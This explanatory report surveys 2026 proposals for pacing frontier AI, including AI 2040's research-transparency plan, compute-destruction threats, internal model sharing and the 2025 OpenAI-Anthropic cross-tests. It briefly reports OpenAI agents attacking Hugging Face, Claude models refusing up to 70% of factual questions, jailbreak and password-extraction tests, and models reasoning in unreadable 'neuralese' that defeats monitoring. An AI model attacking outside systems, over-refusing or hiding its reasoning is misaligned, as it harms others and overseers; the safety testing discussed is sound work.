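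The two governments have so far chosen a more modest approach. Before Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, Campbell (2026) argued in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible. The leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (KSL, *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*). They also extended their trade truce, due to expire on 10 November, by two months (The National, *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods*, 2026). New trade threats could put that truce at risk.

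The channel might let one government ask about an alarming sign before reacting to it, but the other could lie. A pacing deal would need a way to check the answer, and the checks would have to cover American companies as well as Chinese ones. If American developers are ahead, China will be particularly concerned about their unreleased models.

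## Two 2026 proposals to open AI research to rivals

Two proposals from 2026 would give rivals far more than test scores and compute figures. The AI Futures Project proposes making almost all AI research public as it happens. The other proposal, internal model transparency, would let research stay secret but make each laboratory share its unreleased models with its competitors. Either proposal would make it much harder for a known laboratory to build a lead in secret, but would not reveal a model or data centre that its owner never declared.

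The proposals appeared around the time that AI companies' employees asked for a way to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but they don't call for an immediate one. They argue that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" today, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

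Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories don't think any laboratory can realistically slow down alone. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to coordinate the pace of development.

### What AI 2040 would make public

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China would make a deal in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle was to buy time and its second was "total research transparency".

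The project thinks any version of the deal has to meet three conditions. Each government must be able to check how the other uses its compute without relying on trust. Model weights must be safe even from state spies. Ordinary customers must keep access to frontier models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results.

Plan A separates inference data centres from research data centres. Inference data centres only run approved models, for uses such as chatbots, agents and robots. Anyone can send them a request, but only a model's verified output can leave. Research data centres train models and run experiments, so an intelligence explosion would have to happen there. AI systems that do AI research must run there too.

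Companies would still own and operate the research data centres, and each campus would contain several companies' sites. American and Chinese auditors would use their own monitoring devices to make sure that every site logged its activity.

| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, the numbers a model computes as it runs, some training data and some training settings | No human, inside or outside the company |
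| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning | People inside the campus's security boundary |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the research data centre | Everyone |

Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, and any material released would also go into the public database. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would protect the weights, and an auction would decide whose requests went first.

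At that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection would need more than four and a half days to send out the 400-gigabyte weights of a 200-billion-parameter model. A thief with only 1% of the capacity would need well over a year and would have to disguise the weights, because all outgoing data would be public. The limit therefore adds useful extra protection but is not sufficient by itself, especially for smaller models.

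Outsiders could also buy compute in a research data centre and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers. Everyday use of AI would stay more private. Customers could use models behind the frontier without anyone keeping their data, but inference data centres would log riskier work, such as chipmaking or research relevant to engineered pandemics.

### Four options and what each would leak

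The AI Futures Project compared total research transparency with three alternatives.

| Option | How it works | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak | Could the public examine safety cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything except weights and some data is public | About 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers work inside a secure site; they can come and go, and auditors send out approved reports | About 47% | Depends on the redactions |
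| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay inside the site and send nothing out except finished models | About 14% | No |
| Shutdown | Governments ban AI research that uses a lot of compute | No new algorithms to leak | No new safety cases to examine |

The project calls these percentages very rough guesses and would like security experts to improve on them. Filtered transparency leaks nearly half of all progress because researchers can remember a good idea and take it home. Total research transparency does not leak everything, because some progress comes from large datasets that would remain secret.

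How much a leak helps a covert project also depends on how much progress there is to leak. The table compares a 27-fold improvement in efficiency at the declared laboratories, the result of tripling every year for three years, with a single doubling. Both cases assume that each percentage applies to the number of times efficiency doubles.

| Option | Covert project's gain if declared laboratories improve 27-fold | Covert project's gain if they improve twofold |
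|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 9.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 4.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 1.6-fold | 1.1-fold |

A covert project would gain as much from one doubling shared completely openly as from a 27-fold improvement kept strictly secret. This supports Plan A's main defence, which is to prevent most new algorithmic secrets from arising. The Consortium, the body that runs the deal, does this by steering developers towards larger training runs. If that limit failed, total research transparency would help a covert project far more than any other option.

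### Why the project accepts the leaks

The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban and whether a company's safety case is sound. If research stays secret, the only experts with the latest facts will work for the companies those officials regulate. Rival companies could audit each other, and each would have a reason to report a competitor's recklessness, but they might all oppose rules that slowed the whole industry. Publication would let academics, judges and legislators examine the evidence too.

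In Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator who had just run the process behind METR's Frontier Risk Report described how hard it was to work without such openness. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to misalignment, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The evaluator's friend compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers. When other researchers saw the material, they raised many points that the group had not considered.

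Publication should also weaken the motive to race. Suppose a company could improve its models by letting them reason in "neuralese", a form that humans can't read. If research were secret, it might do so for fear that a competitor would do it first. Under Plan A, competitors could copy the method immediately, so the company would lose a way to monitor its models and gain little in return. It would also see if a competitor was trying the same thing. Public training records would also make it harder for a company or government to give a model secret loyalties.

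Some commenters on *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's announcement of the plan, were less convinced. One pointed out that the inventor of a method still gets to use it first, so some motive to race would remain. The same commenter worried that people could use published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. This seems a serious problem for the plan, because auditors can't supervise everyone who has already downloaded a model. Another noted that publication can't be undone, which is a good reason to start with something more limited.

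### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A threatens to destroy the data centres of a country that cheats, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought's Tom Davidson describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other, which would stop sending them if it detected a breach.

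The threat has to be strong because Plan A slows algorithmic progress while letting compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder". They would do useful work under the deal, but if the deal broke down, their owners could use them to drive an intelligence explosion instead. He assumes that each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times as fast. The AI Futures Project's later best guess is six times, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

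| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | Length in 2033 of an explosion that would otherwise take a year | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The 2040 figures come from applying the same multiplier four times, so they are much less reliable than the 2033 ones. But even a fifteen-day explosion would leave little time to detect a breach, agree on what it meant and respond.

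Companies would have to publish the algorithms they discovered, including any that the Consortium then banned as too dangerous to use. This openness would increase the lead a cheat could gain by using all the banned methods at once. Publishing every discovery would not prevent that lead, because it would come from breaking the rules rather than from a secret discovery.

Davidson is most worried that the victim of a breach would not carry out its threat to retaliate. If the United States cheated, it might have already copied its weights and algorithms to a safe place before China could respond. Each country would also keep some chips in storage beyond the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. If the data centres on both sides were destroyed, only those chips would remain, and China would go from having roughly half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as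 much. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also need to destroy American chip factories and much of the American robot industry, and a government might prefer to race rather than go that far.

Davidson suggests a possible fix, which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible but also make a false alarm catastrophic. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of at least one in eleven years would be about 10%.

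The host countries might not cooperate either. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than sovereign countries that would bargain for their own interests. He adds that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable.

Davidson leans towards freezing the stock of chips and letting software improve slowly, the reverse of Plan A. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a version of its plan could mainly limit compute, and that this would be easier to enforce. But total research transparency would then have a bigger downside, because progress would come from software, which is what leaks to covert projects. Davidson suggests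 remedies including tighter security and algorithms that work well only with a great deal of compute.

### Who would accept the plan, and who would act on it

The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike total research transparency. Companies would lose valuable methods to competitors, and the United States would give up part of its lead over China. In Davidson's figures, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. If the deal then collapsed, China would be in a much better position than today.

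The project replies that these companies and governments might accept a weaker version. It has asked for research on whether filtered transparency would be much easier to achieve while keeping many of the benefits. The METR evaluator also expects a more limited system based on outside audits, although that system would make AI systems harder to trust. The employees' letter is not much evidence that companies would go further, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still want to keep its methods secret.

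Openness could also encourage companies to do safety research for show. A company might avoid looking for bad behaviour in its models if it had to publish whatever it found. Under filtered transparency, the results would be less embarrassing because only auditors and other companies would see them. Plan A offers a partial solution, since outsiders could buy compute and run the tests the company had avoided.

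A harder problem is that officials may see the evidence from monitoring and explain it away or fail to act on it. The AI Futures Project's own appendix on how the plan could fail describes regulators who defer to companies, officials who approve unsafe systems because they want the project to succeed, and a leader who decides to push ahead and dares others to intervene.

The threat of destruction gives governments a reason not to cheat deliberately, but it helps less when someone has to decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or whether a rival's odd result is harmless. Public evidence should make a bad excuse harder to sustain, because thousands of outsiders could check it. But those outsiders couldn't force a president to act, and the intelligence explosion might be over before they won the argument.

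### Sharing the models instead of the research

Internal model transparency requires much less. Once a laboratory uses a model internally, it must also let researchers at competing laboratories use it, much as paying customers use a public model. The laboratory can keep its weights, code and training methods private.

The aim is to stop a laboratory from using a private model to pull ahead. Suppose Google DeepMind's Gemini earns an A for science but a B− for coding. Anthropic concentrates on coding until Claude earns an A−, then uses Claude to build a model that earns an A+ for science. Anthropic has turned its lead in coding into a lead in science, Google DeepMind's speciality, so every laboratory feels it has to automate AI research.

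If Google DeepMind could use the same version of Claude, Anthropic would lose that advantage. Google DeepMind might even win, because it could combine Claude's coding with better scientific data that it did not have to share. Each laboratory would have a reason to let someone else pay for the best coding model and to spend its own money elsewhere. If they all did so, automated AI research would advance more slowly, even without a law limiting its speed.

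The effect on a lead depends on how much the shared model helps. Suppose a laboratory starts three months ahead and its internal model doubles its research speed for six months, while a rival without access continues at ordinary speed.

| Rival's research speed | Leader's advantage after six months |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 6 months |
| 1.8 | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 3 months |

With full access, the rival keeps pace and the gap stops growing. But both laboratories now move at double speed, so total progress is faster than before. The proposal's author concedes that this is likely in the short term, and that bringing laggards back into the race would make it harder to agree on a slowdown. Rivals would also be closer together, which increases the danger in the race models if a small advantage decides the winner. In the longer term, the weaker incentive to build coding models might outweigh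 these effects, but the rule would remove only one reason to build them, since they also earn a lot of money from ordinary customers.

Sharing would also let outside researchers look for dangerous behaviour early. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model meant only for research inside OpenAI. Safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found the problem if they had been able to test the model.

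### How much would need checking?

A law covering only American laboratories could require internal model transparency, but Chinese laboratories could then keep automating their research without such a rule. The author thinks China would probably join a wider agreement, because the rule benefits laboratories that are behind. American inspectors would only need to confirm that any model available to a Chinese laboratory's researchers was also available to American researchers. They wouldn't have to monitor data centres or staff.

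That is less work than Plan A would need. It is easy to confirm that a laboratory offers a particular model, but hard to confirm that it has no better one, because the laboratory would have a reason to hide it and could do so in an undeclared data centre. A laboratory could also limit its best model to a team of thirty and say that the model was still in development. The law would need a strict definition of internal use, and somebody inside the laboratory would have to check that the laboratory complied.

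A laboratory could also share a weakened version of its model, which is a problem in government testing too. *Model access for third parties* lists several ways outsiders get worse access than a laboratory's staff, including late release and extra safeguards. An inspector could look for a weakened version by running the same tasks on it and on the internal one, but smaller differences take more tasks to detect. If the internal version solves 50% and the shared one 30%, about 90 tasks on each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the shared version solves 45%, the inspector would need almost 1,600 tasks on each for the same chance.

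A laboratory could also set a price so high that competitors hardly used the model. The usual remedy would be to make the laboratory charge everyone the same, but an unreleased model has no other customers to compare with. A regulator would therefore have to estimate what the model costs to run, which depends on details the laboratory keeps secret. It would also have to stop the laboratory from offering a fair price but allowing very few requests.

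Competitors might hesitate to use the model even at a fair price. To get help with their research, Google DeepMind's staff would have to send their code and plans to Anthropic's computers. Anthropic would have to promise not to look at them, and Google DeepMind could not easily check that it kept the promise. The author believes the problems of weakened versions and high prices can be solved, but warns that the US government lacks the technical staff to enforce rules on internal models. For now, the claim that little needs checking seems true only of the models that laboratories disclose.

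### Using only public models for research

Brinton proposes a simpler rule that would let laboratories use only publicly released models for their own AI research. The public, as well as competitors, could then use whatever was speeding up the leader's work. He doesn't think the rule would slow AI enough by itself, but he thinks it would leave companies' revenue largely intact and let the United States stay ahead of China.

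The rule would have removed most of the research advantage that Anthropic gained from its roughly five-point internal lead in 2026, since the company would have had to either release each model or not use it for research. It also avoids disputes over what to charge competitors, because ordinary customers would be paying for the same model. Employees could easily recognise a breach, since an engineer who used an unreleased model to write training code would know that this broke the rule.

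The main drawback is that a laboratory might release a powerful model too early, because it could no longer benefit from the model while it finished the safeguards. If it judged the model too dangerous to release, it would have to do without the model's help. Brinton would see that as the purpose of the rule, but a commercial laboratory would be tempted to call the model safe. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns about the opposite case, in which a laboratory delays release and only a few people can see how quickly AI is advancing.

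AI 2040 includes a milder version of the idea. Among the policies it recommends adopting soon is a limit on how far internal models can run ahead of public ones. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes this recommendation despite criticising the plan. A limit of, say, one month would let a laboratory test a model in internal use before releasing it. The limit would also require a reliable record of when the laboratory first used the model.

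### What OpenAI and Anthropic shared in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have already let each other test their models once, in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface and compared them with four of its own models, including o3. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

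In the exercise's tests of factual accuracy, which restricted tools such as web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes. The Claude models did well at protecting a secret password that users tried to extract, but less well than o3 at resisting other attempts to get around their safeguards. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than reasoning models. OpenAI said the tests were fairly simple to run, and that shared software and standards would make future ones easier.

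These tests are a limited precedent for finding a hidden lead because they mostly measured how the models tended to behave, not the most they could do. OpenAI also warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Some of its tests reused conversations that people had designed to make particular OpenAI models fail, so a Claude model might pass them and still have weaknesses of its own.

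Cooperation on safety tests also did not extend to helping a competitor build models. In the month the two companies published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Internal model transparency would force Anthropic to allow that use. Cotra writes that laboratories have tried sharing evidence about risk privately and found it very difficult for social and legal reasons.

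The exercise also covered only publicly available models. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI was preparing that summer, or the experimental model that had done well at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
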